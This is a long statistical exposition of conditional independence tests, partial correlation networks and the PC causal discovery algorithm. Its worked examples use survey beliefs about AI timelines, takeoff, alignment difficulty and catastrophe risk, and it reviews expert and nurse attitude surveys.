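Partial correlation can miss a conditional dependence when opposite correlations in different groups cancel out. Suppose half of respondents expect a fast takeoff and take short timelines as bad news, because they leave less time to prepare. The other half expect a slow takeoff and take short timelines as good news, because they leave less spare computing power for an AI to exploit. If T and D correlate at 0.4 in the fast group and −0.4 in the slow group, with the same spread in both, their partial correlation given K is zero. An analyst who looked at each group separately would see that T matters to D.

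The opposite error occurs when a straight line fits a curved relationship badly. Suppose equal numbers of respondents expect slow, moderate and fast takeoff. On five-point scales, their average answers for both T and D are 2 in the slow and moderate groups and 4 in the fast group. Inside each group, T and D vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they are conditionally independent given K. A straight line fitted to averages of 2, 2 and 4 is too low by a third of a point at both ends and too high by two thirds in the middle. T and D share these errors, so their partial correlation is 0.31. With 179 respondents, the Fisher z test would almost certainly indicate a direct link that doesn't exist. The error is easy to avoid here by giving each takeoff group its own average instead of fitting a line.

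Even with the right averages, the test can go wrong if people with extreme views on takeoff also vary more in their other answers. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, construct such a case by multiplying two independent random variables by the same third variable. The products are conditionally independent given the third variable and have zero partial correlation, but the usual test's formula understates the relevant variance by a factor of three. In large samples, a nominal 5% test therefore wrongly rejects conditional independence about 26% of the time.

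Their own test, the generalised covariance measure, corrects for both the curve and the variance. The analyst predicts T and D from K with any regression method that predicts well enough, multiplies each respondent's two residuals together, and divides the average product by a standard error computed from the products. The test would still miss the dependence among respondents whose correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel, because it too averages over everyone.

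### Scales, percentages, years and "never"

Questionnaires record beliefs in discrete categories, even though the beliefs themselves may vary continuously. A respondent who ticks "fast" on a five-point takeoff question might mean somewhat fast or extremely fast. Respondents who choose that category still differ on K, and those differences can keep T and D correlated after the analyst controls for the recorded answer. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) show in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* that ordinary tests can then lead to false conclusions about the underlying variables.

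How much this matters depends on the number of steps and the strength of the links. Take the chain T → K → D again, with normally distributed beliefs, and coarsen only the answers on K. The partial correlation of T and D should be zero:

| How the survey records K | Both links 0.5 | Both links 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly | 0 | 0 |
| Five equally common categories | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Two categories, split at the median | 0.11 | 0.39 |

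With links of 0.5, a five-point scale does little harm, because the partial correlation it leaves given K is 0.04, too small for any existing survey of these beliefs to detect. A yes-or-no question is riskier, and any coarse scale is a problem when the links are strong. Random error in the answers has a similar effect.

A polychoric correlation is meant to undo the coarsening. It assumes that each answer reflects an underlying normal variable cut at certain thresholds. If 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of respondents choose the five points of a scale, the cuts lie at −1.28, −0.52, 0.52 and 1.28 standard deviations. The polychoric correlation is the correlation between the underlying variables that best reproduces how often each pair of answers occurs together. Suppose 300 people answer two yes-or-no questions, half say yes to each, and 100 say yes to both. The ordinary correlation of their answers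 is 0.33, while the polychoric one is 0.5. Putting polychoric correlations into the partial correlation formula recovers the zero in the chain, provided the normal model is right.

The Fisher z test overstates the precision of these correlations because it doesn't account for the information lost when answers are coarse. For questions split at the median and a true correlation near zero, 179 respondents provide only as much information as about 73 would with exact answers. The 2024 test by Sun and colleagues accounts for the loss but reduces every answer to two categories. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that uses every combination of answers. A pair of five-point questions has 25 combinations, each of which gives an equation for the same underlying correlation, and the test weights these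 equations to get the most precise estimate. The 2025 test is the better choice for small surveys with five-point scales.

Percentages raise a different problem, because equal gaps don't mean equal differences of opinion. Moving from 1% to 10% on p(doom) is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 59%. On the logit scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], the first move is 2.4 units and the second is 0.4. This scale also suits respondents who reason forward by multiplying probabilities, since for small probabilities that is roughly the same as adding logits.

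The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the analyst has to substitute another number for those answers, and the choice matters a great deal. Replacing 0% with 0.5% puts those respondents 2.3 units below someone who answers 5%, while replacing it with 0.01% puts them 6.3 units below. A few zeros can then determine the correlation. Rounding also has more influence, because the logit magnifies the difference between 0.3% and 1%, which a respondent thinking in round numbers may not intend.

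Answers about the number of years until AGI have a long tail. On the raw scale, the gap between 5 and 15 years counts the same as the gap between 105 and 115, and one answer of 1,000 years can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Taking the logarithm of the number of years fixes most of this. However, "never" has no logarithm, and dropping the respondents who gave that answer removes some of the least worried people from the sample.

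Replacing each answer with its rank handles all of these. "Never" becomes the longest timeline, 0% becomes the lowest probability, and people who give the same round number share a rank. Raw percentages and logits have the same order, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. Averin and colleagues caution that zero partial rank correlation isn't generally equivalent to conditional independence. The discrepancy is small if the underlying beliefs are normally distributed: in the chain with links of 0.5, the partial rank correlation is 0.008 instead of zero. Ranks are therefore a sensible default for percentages and years, but they don't restore the detail lost in coarse answers, and partial rank correlation can't detect the cancelling correlations of the fast and slow groups.

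### Tests with fewer assumptions

If every answer is a category, an analyst can use a chi-squared test, which doesn't assume linear relations or normal distributions. Within each level of K, it compares the number of people with each combination of T and D with the number expected under independence. With five-point scales, the 179 respondents would be spread over 125 combinations of T, D and K. Controlling for A as well would raise that to 625, and most combinations would be empty. Ordinal regression works better with small samples. The analyst predicts a five-point D from K, with and without T, and tests whether adding T improves the fit, but has to choose the right form for the relation.

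Kernel tests check for dependence of almost any shape. After a flexible regression removes the influence of K, they compare every pair of respondents to test whether people with similar T also have similar D. They could detect the cancelling correlations. Most versions are designed for continuous answers, which makes them awkward to use on questionnaires that mix percentages with five-point scales.

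*MixCIT* (Gao, Gan and Ghosal, 2026) presents a kernel test for such mixtures. For each respondent, the test finds people with matching answers on K and measures how similar their answers on D are. It then does the same with people who match on both K and T. If T adds no information about D beyond K, the D answers should be equally similar in both groups. The test uses exact matches for categorical answers and nearest neighbours for continuous ones.

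This flexibility requires many more respondents. To detect a dependence half as strong, the Fisher z test needs about four times as many people. Gao and colleagues prove a detection threshold for their test on continuous or mixed data, but it shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many people. With a few hundred respondents, a kernel test is useful for catching a strong relation that partial correlation missed, but a null result from it is even weaker evidence of independence than a null result from partial correlation.

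No test can remove this trade-off entirely. Shah and Peters proved that if the conditioning variable is continuous, a test that keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

The proof encodes one answer in the digits of another. Suppose a respondent gives a 37% chance of fast takeoff and expects AGI in 14 years. The proof changes the 37 to 37.00014 and alters everyone else's answer in the same way. The new K is almost identical to the old one, but it now contains each person's timeline, so T adds no further information about D, and the two are conditionally independent given K. Because the change can be arbitrarily small, no test can reliably distinguish the altered data from the original. A test that detects conditional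 dependence in the original data will therefore also report it in the altered data, where there is none.

Real respondents don't encode their timelines in the fifth decimal place of another answer. An analyst can rule out such cases by assuming that people with nearly the same K have similar distributions of T and D. The theorem implies that every useful test needs some assumption of this kind, so the analyst has to base it on knowledge of the subject rather than on the data alone.

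It also doesn't apply when the conditioning answer takes only a few values, because the analyst can then test T and D separately within each level of K and combine the results. Repeatedly shuffling the T answers among people with the same K shows how large a relation chance alone would produce, without assuming normality or linearity. For the 2023 AI Impacts data, this suggests sorting the takeoff percentages into five groups of about 36 people and shuffling within them. Some dependence remains after sorting, but with links of around 0.5 it is only about 0.04, far too small to detect with 179 people. Adding alignment difficulty would split at most 90 people into 25 groups, an average of fewer than four in each, so the analyst would have to go back to a model such as partial correlation on ranks.

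## Partial correlation networks of AI attitudes

Attitude researchers often want to see all the links among fifteen or thirty survey questions at once. In a partial correlation network, also called a Gaussian graphical model, each question is a point. An undirected line, or edge, joins two questions if their answers remain correlated after controlling for the answers to all the others. For normally distributed answers, a missing edge means that the answers to those two questions are conditionally independent given all the rest.

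### From a correlation matrix to a network

Call the inverse of the correlation matrix Θ, and its entry for answers i and j θij. Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, give the conversion to partial correlations:

r(i,j · all others) = −θij / √(θii × θjj).

If θij is zero, the network has no edge there.

In the constructed graph T → K → D ← A, with a correlation of 0.5 along each arrow, the diagonal entries of Θ are 1.33 for timelines (T), 1.83 for takeoff (K), 1.50 for alignment difficulty (A) and 2.00 for catastrophe (D).

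| Pair | Correlation | Entry in Θ | Network edge | Arrow in the causal graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and K | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.43 | yes |
| K and D | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.52 | yes |
| A and D | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.58 | yes |
| T and D | 0.25 | 0 | none | no |
| T and A | 0 | 0 | none | no |
| K and A | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | no |

The graph has three arrows, but the network has a fourth edge, between K and A. Its weight is −0.50/√(1.83 × 1.50) = −0.30, and it comes from controlling for the collider D. In general, a network joins any two variables that are connected by an arrow or that directly cause the same third variable. Epskamp and Fried therefore warn against reading such a network as a causal graph with the arrowheads removed.

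In this example, two clues point to the false edge between K and A. Their ordinary correlation is zero, which readers would not see in a figure showing only the network. The edge is also negative, although a higher value always means a more worried answer. Epskamp and Fried suggest looking for a common effect when an edge is negative but theory predicts a positive one.

A hidden common cause also creates edges. Suppose a shared disposition correlates at 0.7 with each of the four answers, and no belief influences any other. Every pair of answers then correlates at 0.49, and the network has all six possible edges, each with a partial correlation of 0.25. Controlling for the other answers removes only part of the disposition's influence, because each answer is an imperfect measure of it.

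Epskamp and Fried prefer undirected networks for exploratory work, partly because no two of them are equivalent, whereas different causal graphs can be. But these networks avoid that ambiguity only by leaving out direction, so they can't show whether respondents reason forwards or backwards.

### Deciding which edges to keep

The analyst needs a rule for dropping edges that are due to chance. Testing each edge separately works badly with many questions. Thirty-two questions form 496 pairs, so tests at the 5% level would produce about 25 false edges if every true partial correlation were zero.

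Most attitude researchers use the graphical lasso instead. It looks for the matrix Θ that maximises

log det Θ − trace(SΘ) − λ Σ|θij|,

where S is the sample correlation matrix and the sum runs over all entries off the diagonal. The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the data. The third is a penalty that grows with the size of the entries, which shrinks all of them and sets the smallest to exactly zero. The analyst controls the penalty through λ. With λ at zero, the result is the ordinary inverse, and with λ above the largest correlation in the data, no edge remains.

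The usual practice is to fit about a hundred networks with different values of λ and choose the one with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC). Foygel and Drton (2010), in *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models*, define it as

EBIC = −2L + E ln n + 4γE ln m,

where L is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit), E the number of edges, n the number of respondents and m the number of questions. The analyst sets γ between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes each edge more expensive. In simulations that started from 100 observations of ten variables, Foygel and Drton found that γ = 0, the ordinary BIC, let in too many false edges. They considered 0.5 a good compromise, although it missed more of the weak true edges.

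The four-belief example shows what this procedure does to the false edge between K and A. As λ falls, the graphical lasso produces only three networks. The table gives their EBIC (γ = 0.5) relative to that of the empty network, assuming that the sample correlations equal the population values. The EBIC values come from refitting each network without the penalty, as Foygel and Drton do.

| λ | Edges | EBIC with 40 respondents | EBIC with 90 respondents |
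| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 or more | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 to 0.5 | T–K, K–D, A–D | −15.1 | −55.9 |
| below 0.13 | T–K, K–D, A–D, K–A | −13.4 | −59.2 |

With 40 respondents, the analyst would choose the network whose edges match the causal arrows, but only because the sample is too small to justify a fourth edge. With 90, she would choose the network that includes that false edge. The partial correlation of −0.30 is real, so collecting more data makes her more likely to include the edge and mistake it for a causal link.

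A missing edge, like a non-significant test, may only reflect a small sample. Epskamp and Fried estimated a network of 20 symptoms from 221 people with some symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, and found 87 of the 190 possible edges. When they used only 50 of those people, the network had no edges.

An analyst with only T, K, A and D has six pairs and doesn't need the lasso. Six ordinary partial correlations with confidence intervals would be more informative, since they show how large a missing edge could be. The lasso is useful for long questionnaires, but most attitude questions have five-point answers, and researchers usually run it on polychoric correlations. *GraphInfer* (2026), which presents software for fitting such models, cautions that the proofs behind the EBIC cover normally distributed data and that using it with mixed or sparse categorical answers is a heuristic.

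### How stable the edges are

*Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy* (Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried, 2016) recommends checking every estimated network with a bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and then refits the network. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each edge form its interval. If two edges have wide, overlapping intervals, the original network is weak evidence about which is stronger. The paper advises against using these intervals to test whether an edge is zero, because the lasso has already selected which edges to keep.

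Many network studies also rank questions by centrality. The simplest measure is strength, the sum of the absolute weights of a question's edges. Epskamp and colleagues simulated 500 people answering eight questions that were all equally central in the true network. The estimated network looked very similar to the true one, but some questions appeared much more central than others. To check a ranking, they drop random groups of respondents and recompute it. Their stability coefficient is the largest share of respondents an analyst can drop and still have a 95% probability that the new centralities correlate at 0.7 or more with the originals. They recommend a value above 0.5.

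These checks measure sampling error only. With 1,000 respondents, the false edge between K and A would appear in practically every resample.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, drew a network of beliefs much closer to T, K, A and D. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 experts took part. They rated nine statements, based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The last column gives the closest of the four beliefs, if any.

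| Statement, shortened | Agree | Mean | Closest belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 2.98 | T |
| 2. Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 3.34 | none |
| 3. Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | T, loosely |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 3.06 | A |
| 5. People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 3.13 | D |
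| 6. We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 2.76 | A |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.39 | A |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | none |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | D |

None of the statements is about takeoff speed (K) or requires respondents to give a probability. Statement 1 combines a view on timing with a view on whether AGI deserves attention, so it is a poor measure of T.

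Field's network contains statements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which had the strongest correlations, and a question about how soon respondents *want* someone to build AGI. An edge connects two answers if they correlate at 0.25 or more with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value condition doesn't exclude any edges, because a correlation of 0.25 is significant even with 87 respondents, the number who reached the last third of the survey.

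Field found two clusters and interpreted them as distinct worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, AIs will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, the risks are overstated and AGI should come sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

The network is weak evidence for two separate worldviews. Statements 4, 5 and 6 are reassuring, while 7 and 9 are worrying. If experts varied only along one scale from relaxed to worried, and each statement correlated with that scale at 0.6 or −0.6, statements worded in the same direction would correlate at 0.36 and those worded in opposite directions at −0.36. Field's rule, taken literally, draws only the positive correlations, so this single scale would appear as two clusters. Recoding all the answers so that higher means more worried would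 merge them. Showing that experts fall into two camps would require finding few of them in the middle of the scale.

The edges are also ordinary correlations, so they don't distinguish direct links from indirect ones. Suppose an expert thinks AIs will be mere tools (4), concludes that people can always switch them off (6), and concludes from that alone that the risks are overstated (5). If each step has a correlation of 0.5, statements 4 and 5 correlate at 0.25, just enough for an edge in Field's network. A partial correlation network would leave that edge out.

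To draw a partial correlation network, an analyst would need the full correlation matrix for the six answers, including the weak and negative correlations that Field's figure omits, and the number of people who answered all six questions. Even if all 111 did, a test at the 5% level would miss about a quarter of true partial correlations of 0.25, the size that the shared disposition produced above. Pooling safety researchers with academics is also a concern, because the two groups answered several questions very differently. A network relevant to forward or bottom-line inference would also need a question about takeoff and one asking for an explicit probability of catastrophe.

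Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). That could be because the research persuades people, or because worried people read more of it. Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages between two rounds of ratings. Three were about the dangers of AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The result doesn't clearly support the idea that the research persuades people, though one short passage is a weak test.

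### Networks of nurses' attitudes

Nursing researchers have applied the full method to attitudes about AI at work, with much larger samples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Associated Factors*, surveyed 1,828 registered nurses in China on 15 five-point items. They ran the graphical lasso on polychoric correlations with γ = 0.5 and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples. They had estimated by simulation that they needed 1,203 respondents, more than ten times Field's sample, for an 80% chance of recovering at least 80% of the edges.

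The most central item was the hope of acquiring the skills to use AI, but its centrality was not significantly different from that of the next two items, fear that AI would endanger patients and unease about its future use in nursing. The order at the top was therefore uncertain, even though the ranking was stable overall, with a good stability coefficient of 0.75. Wording may also have contributed to the item's centrality, because the questionnaire included a nearly identical hope, to receive training in AI, and near-duplicate items tend to have strong edges between them.

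Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses*, studied 498 experienced nurses who train others and 533 interns. The survey's 32 items covered knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, and the lasso kept 179 of the 496 possible edges. The most central item measured dread of AI. The two groups' networks differed significantly (p = 0.023), so the pooled network may not describe either group well.

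Zeng and colleagues conclude that fear dominates nurses' thinking about AI and has the greatest impact on their overall attitude. But fear would also be central in the network if it were mostly a result of the other attitudes. For example, nurses might have become afraid after deciding that AI was unethical and a threat to their welfare, in which case reducing their fear would not change those opinions.

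Sun, Liu and their co-authors used a centrality measure called "expected influence", a name that can lead readers into the same mistake. An item's expected influence is the sum of its edge weights, with their signs kept. In the constructed network of four beliefs, D has the highest expected influence, at 1.10, even though it is the only belief that influences none of the others. K follows at 0.65, T at 0.43 and A at 0.28.

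### Assuming the arrows

Unlike a partial correlation network, a structural equation model has arrows, but the researcher draws them before looking at the data. Software then finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the observed correlations. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) fits such a model to a 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults. Its arrows run from demographic traits and four cultural values (individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology) to the perceived benefits of AI, and from all of these to support for using AI, managing it carefully and regulating it.

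In the estimated model, perceived benefit strongly raises support for using AI but has much less effect on support for managing or regulating it. The model fitted the data adequately, with a comparative fit index of 0.903 out of 1. Removing the arrows from cultural values to the outcomes lowered the index to 0.822, and removing those from perceived benefit to support lowered it to 0.882.

These comparisons show that the variables are related in ways the smaller models can't reproduce, but not which way the influence runs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that models with different arrows can produce the same correlations, and say the main evidence for their own model is theoretical. The theory is plausible for cultural values, because people form broad values from many experiences, and in 2021 AI was hardly prominent enough to change them.

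The arrows from perceived benefit to support are harder to defend. Someone may support AI because she expects it to be useful, or she may like the technology first and credit it with benefits afterwards, as in bottom-line inference. We can't tell from the data which is true. Reversing all six arrows between benefit and support would give exactly the same fit, because the model connects every value and demographic trait to every outcome and allows the unexplained parts of the answers to correlate within each group of outcomes.

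## The PC algorithm worked through on four AI beliefs

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had to draw their arrows before they looked at the data. With the PC algorithm, the analyst supplies only the survey answers and a test of conditional independence, and gets back the arrows that the test results justify. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the algorithm, named after their first initials, in 1991. It relies on the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden confounders. Averin and colleagues add a fourth assumption, that every test result is correct, and consider it the most fragile of the four in practice.

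### The steps

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge.
2. Test each pair for independence, at first without controls, then controlling for one other variable, then for two, and so on. Take the controls only from variables that still share an edge with one of the pair. When a pair tests independent, delete its edge and record the controls as its separating set.
3. Find every triple X–Z–Y in which no edge joins X and Y. If Z is not in the separating set of X and Y, make it a collider: X → Z ← Y.
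4. Give an edge a direction wherever the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider. Repeat until nothing changes.

Restricting the controls in step 2 saves tests without losing anything in principle. Colombo and Maathuis (2012) explain in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* that two variables with no arrow between them become independent given the direct causes of one of them, and those causes are always among its neighbours.

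Step 3 works because the separating set of X and Y would have to include Z if Z were the middle of a chain or the centre of a fork. If the set doesn't include Z, Z must be a collider.

For step 4, suppose the survey also asked about support for a pause in AI development, and that this support depended only on the probability of catastrophe (D). After step 3 produces K → D ← A, the edge between D and support for a pause must point away from D. If it pointed towards D, D would be a collider between takeoff (K) and support for a pause, and the algorithm would already have found that collider in step 3.

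### A run without sampling error

This example reuses the constructed graph T → K → D ← A, with a correlation of 0.5 along each arrow and test results that all match the population.

| Pair | Controls | Partial correlation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and K, K and D, A and D | none | 0.50 each | keep |
| T and D | none | 0.25 | keep |
| T and A, K and A | none | 0 each | delete both, separating sets empty |
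| T and K | D | 0.45 | keep |
| T and D | K | 0 | delete, separating set K |
| K and D | T | 0.45 | keep |
| K and D | A | 0.58 | keep |
| A and D | K | 0.58 | keep |

After these eleven tests, no belief has more than two neighbours, so no pair has two variables left to control for and step 2 ends. The remaining edges form the line T–K–D–A.

Step 3 applies to two triples. In T–K–D, the separating set of T and D contains K, so K is not a collider. In K–D–A, the separating set of K and A is empty, so D is a collider and the edges become K → D ← A. Step 4 orients no further edges, since neither direction of T–K creates a loop or a new collider. The result is T–K → D ← A, with the edge between timelines (T) and takeoff (K) undirected.

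### What the equivalence class leaves open

That undirected edge stands for two causal graphs. In T → K → D ← A, respondents infer takeoff speed from timelines, and in T ← K → D ← A, they infer timelines from takeoff speed. The two graphs are in the same equivalence class because they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two causes are not joined by an edge. By a general theorem, causal graphs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they share both of these features.

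If the test results are right and the other assumptions hold, PC finds the whole Markov equivalence class. No method can get more from conditional independences alone. How far this narrows down the rival explanations depends on which one is true.

| How respondents reason | Edges | Directions PC can find | Graphs in the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward inference, with T, K and A independent | T–D, K–D, A–D | all three, into D | 1 |
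| Forward inference, with T → K added | the same three and T–K | the three into D | 2 |
| Bottom-line inference | T–D, K–D, A–D | none | 4 |
| Every pair linked directly | all six | none | 24 |

Forward inference produces a distinctive pattern of conditional independences as long as views on alignment (A) are independent of views on timelines (T) and takeoff (K). Bottom-line inference, in which respondents start from D, produces the same pattern as three other graphs, in which they start from T, K or A, derive D from it and fit the remaining two answers to D. PC can therefore rule out bottom-line inference but can't distinguish it from those three alternatives.

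With all six edges present, there are no unshielded triples, so PC orients no edges. All 24 orderings of the four beliefs fit equally well. This is awkward for defenders of forward inference who, like Kokotajlo, expect good reasoners' beliefs to be heavily correlated, because the pattern that would support their view disappears if A is also linked to T and K.

### The same run with 59 respondents

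Now suppose 59 people answer, the same number as at the Summit on Existential Security, and the analyst uses the Fisher z test at the 5% level. The data are made up, and the true graph is still T → K → D ← A.

The test misses each correlation of 0.5 in fewer than 2% of samples. But the correlation between T and D is only 0.25, and the test misses it in 52% of samples.

When that happens, PC deletes the edge between T and D at the start and records an empty separating set. It therefore never tests T and D given K, the test that would have shown K's role. The remaining edges, T–K–D–A, are still correct, and the error appears only in step 3. K is not in the separating set of T and D, so the rule makes it a collider, T → K ← D. The triple K–D–A still requires K → D ← A, so the edge between K and D now has to point both ways.

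Colombo and Maathuis describe exactly this conflict. In the R package they examined, the later decision simply overwrote the earlier one:

- If the software handles K–D–A last, the output is T → K → D ← A. This is the true graph, but only by luck. The arrow from T to K comes from the mistaken test, and the software would draw it just the same if respondents had inferred timelines from takeoff.
- If it handles T–K–D last, the output is T → K ← D ← A. An analyst would report that people adjust their takeoff views to fit their probability of catastrophe, which nobody in this population does.

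This error is systematic. An indirect correlation is always weaker than the direct ones that produce it, so many samples are large enough to detect the direct correlations but not the indirect one. In such samples, PC misclassifies chains and forks as colliders.

In bottom-line inference, D causes T, K and A. Suppose the correlation along each arrow is 0.5, so that T, K and A correlate with one another at 0.25. With 59 respondents, the test misses all three of those correlations in roughly one sample in five. PC then usually draws three arrows into D, which is forward inference, the opposite of the true structure. The error isn't visible in the output because no two colliders conflict.

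Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, give a similar example, a chain of three variables in which each affects the next with a coefficient of only 0.2. PC deletes the link between the two ends after a test with no controls, then turns the chain into a collider. They point out that nobody could detect the mistake from the finished graph and the list of tests without further tests or expert knowledge.

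### The significance threshold

Six pairs, each with four possible sets of controls, allow at most 24 tests on four beliefs. The significance level applies to all of them, but it doesn't control the chance that the final graph is wrong. Colombo and Maathuis treat it as a tuning parameter. In the constructed example it trades one error for another:

| Significance level | T–D correlation missed, 59 respondents | T–D correlation missed, 179 respondents | An independent pair passes the test without controls |
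| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 75% | 21% | 1% |
| 5% | 52% | 8% | 5% |
| 20% | 26% | 2% | 20% |

A small sample therefore needs a lenient significance level. PC never restores an edge it has deleted, but a later test with controls may still remove a false edge between two independent beliefs.

*Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, by Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), proves that the algorithm finds the right edges in large samples. The proof adds up the error probabilities of all the tests the algorithm might run. It uses a significance level that falls as the sample grows, which keeps the cut-off halfway between zero and the weakest nonzero correlation. In the four-belief graph, the weakest is the partial correlation of −0.15 between T and A given D. By the same reasoning, an analyst would need about 1,700 respondents to keep the chance of any error among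 the 24 tests below 5%. That figure is a worst case, since PC needs only eleven of those tests and the weakest dependence among the eleven is 0.25. Still, it is about ten times the number of people who probably answered on T, K and D in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

### What the variants repair

In the original algorithm, the order of the variables in the data file can affect the result. Deleting an edge changes which variables count as neighbours, and so which ones the algorithm can control for when it tests the next pair. Colombo and Maathuis showed how large this effect can be by running PC on 5,361 gene measurements from 63 yeast organisms, with the genes in 25 random orders. Each run kept roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared in every run, and about 2,000 appeared in half the runs or fewer.

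Their version, **PC-stable**, updates the list of neighbours only after each round of tests, so the order no longer affects which edges remain. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) notes that this takes more tests. On the four beliefs, it takes twelve instead of eleven. It doesn't help with the 59 respondents, though, because PC runs the tests without controls first and so deletes the edge between T and D whatever the order.

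The order also determines which of two conflicting arrows the algorithm keeps. Colombo and Maathuis suggest finding all the colliders before drawing any, and putting an arrowhead at each end of an edge where they conflict. The output would then be T → K ↔ D ← A. The double-headed arrow here only marks a contradiction and has no causal meaning.

The **conservative** rule addresses the mistaken separating set. For each triple, it tests whether the two outer variables are independent given every set of controls taken from their neighbours. In the 59-person sample, T and D would test independent with no controls, and usually also given K. K is then in some of the separating sets but not all, so the rule labels the triple ambiguous and doesn't direct it. The same rule would usually stop PC from showing bottom-line inference as forward inference.

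This caution can make the conservative rule miss true colliders. The rule recognises the true collider K → D ← A only if the tests also find that K and A are *dependent* given D, and given D and T. With 59 respondents, the tests miss at least one of these dependences in at least 37% of samples. Colombo and Maathuis found that the rule often left very few triples unambiguous, so they proposed a majority rule, which makes the middle variable a collider if it belongs to fewer than half of the separating sets.

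*Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016) presents another variant, PC-p, which calculates a p-value for each edge so that the analyst can estimate what share of the edges are false. This guards against claiming too many links, but the larger danger with four beliefs and 59 respondents is deleting too many.

**Bootstrapping** shows how much the graph depends on who happened to answer. The analyst runs the algorithm on many resamples of the respondents and counts how often each arrow appears. If the observed correlation between T and D is 0.25, about half of the resamples will keep the edge on the first pass. The arrows around K will then differ from one resample to the next, so the analyst will know not to trust them. But in about one sample in eight, the observed correlation will be 0.10 or less by chance. At 0.10, nearly nine in ten resamples will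 repeat the mistaken deletion of the edge, so the false collider will look stable.

Even arrows that are stable in a very large sample can rest on a false assumption. Lortaraprasert, Manoret and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bayesian Network Analysis to Reveal Complex Natures of Relationships*, applied a different search algorithm to 41,773 people's answers to 36 questions about romantic attachment. They averaged 3,000 resampled networks, and the number of arrows settled at about 123. But the questionnaire's designers had chosen those 36 questions because they correlated with two underlying traits, anxiety and avoidance. If each trait is a common cause of many of the answers, the arrows between answers may not represent any real causal effects. The same problem would arise if a shared disposition caused T, K, A and D.

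### Directions from background knowledge

The conditional independence tests left the edge between T and K undirected, so its direction has to come from other information. Most PC software lets the analyst forbid or require particular arrows. Nobody knows in general whether people form views on timelines before views on takeoff, but some facts about respondents clearly came before both.

For example, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Opinions about AI in 2023 can't have changed where someone went to university, so the analyst can require an arrow from place of study to T. Suppose that place of study affects K, if at all, only by way of T. There are two possible results:

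- Place of study and K are correlated but become independent given T. T is then not a collider, and step 4 gives T → K.
- Place of study and K are independent without controls. T is then a collider, so the arrow is K → T.

This reasoning fails if place of study also affects takeoff views directly, because an edge between the two would shield the triple. It also needs a large sample. If place of study correlates with T at 0.2, and T with K at 0.5, the first result implies a correlation of only 0.1 between place of study and K. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation requires about 780 people, and probably only about 184 answered on both T and K in 2023. With a smaller sample, the PC algorithm would usually miss the correlation and draw K → T whichever arrow was right.

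### Directions from the shape of the errors

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, can find the direction of an edge even when there are only two variables. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error, that the errors are independent of one another, and that at most one error follows a normal distribution. Like PC, it also assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

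In a constructed example, T is one point above or below average, equally often. K equals T plus an independent error that is also plus or minus one. The analyst fits one straight line predicting K from T and another predicting T from K, then examines the residuals.

| T | Error | K | K minus its prediction from T | T minus its prediction from K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
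| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

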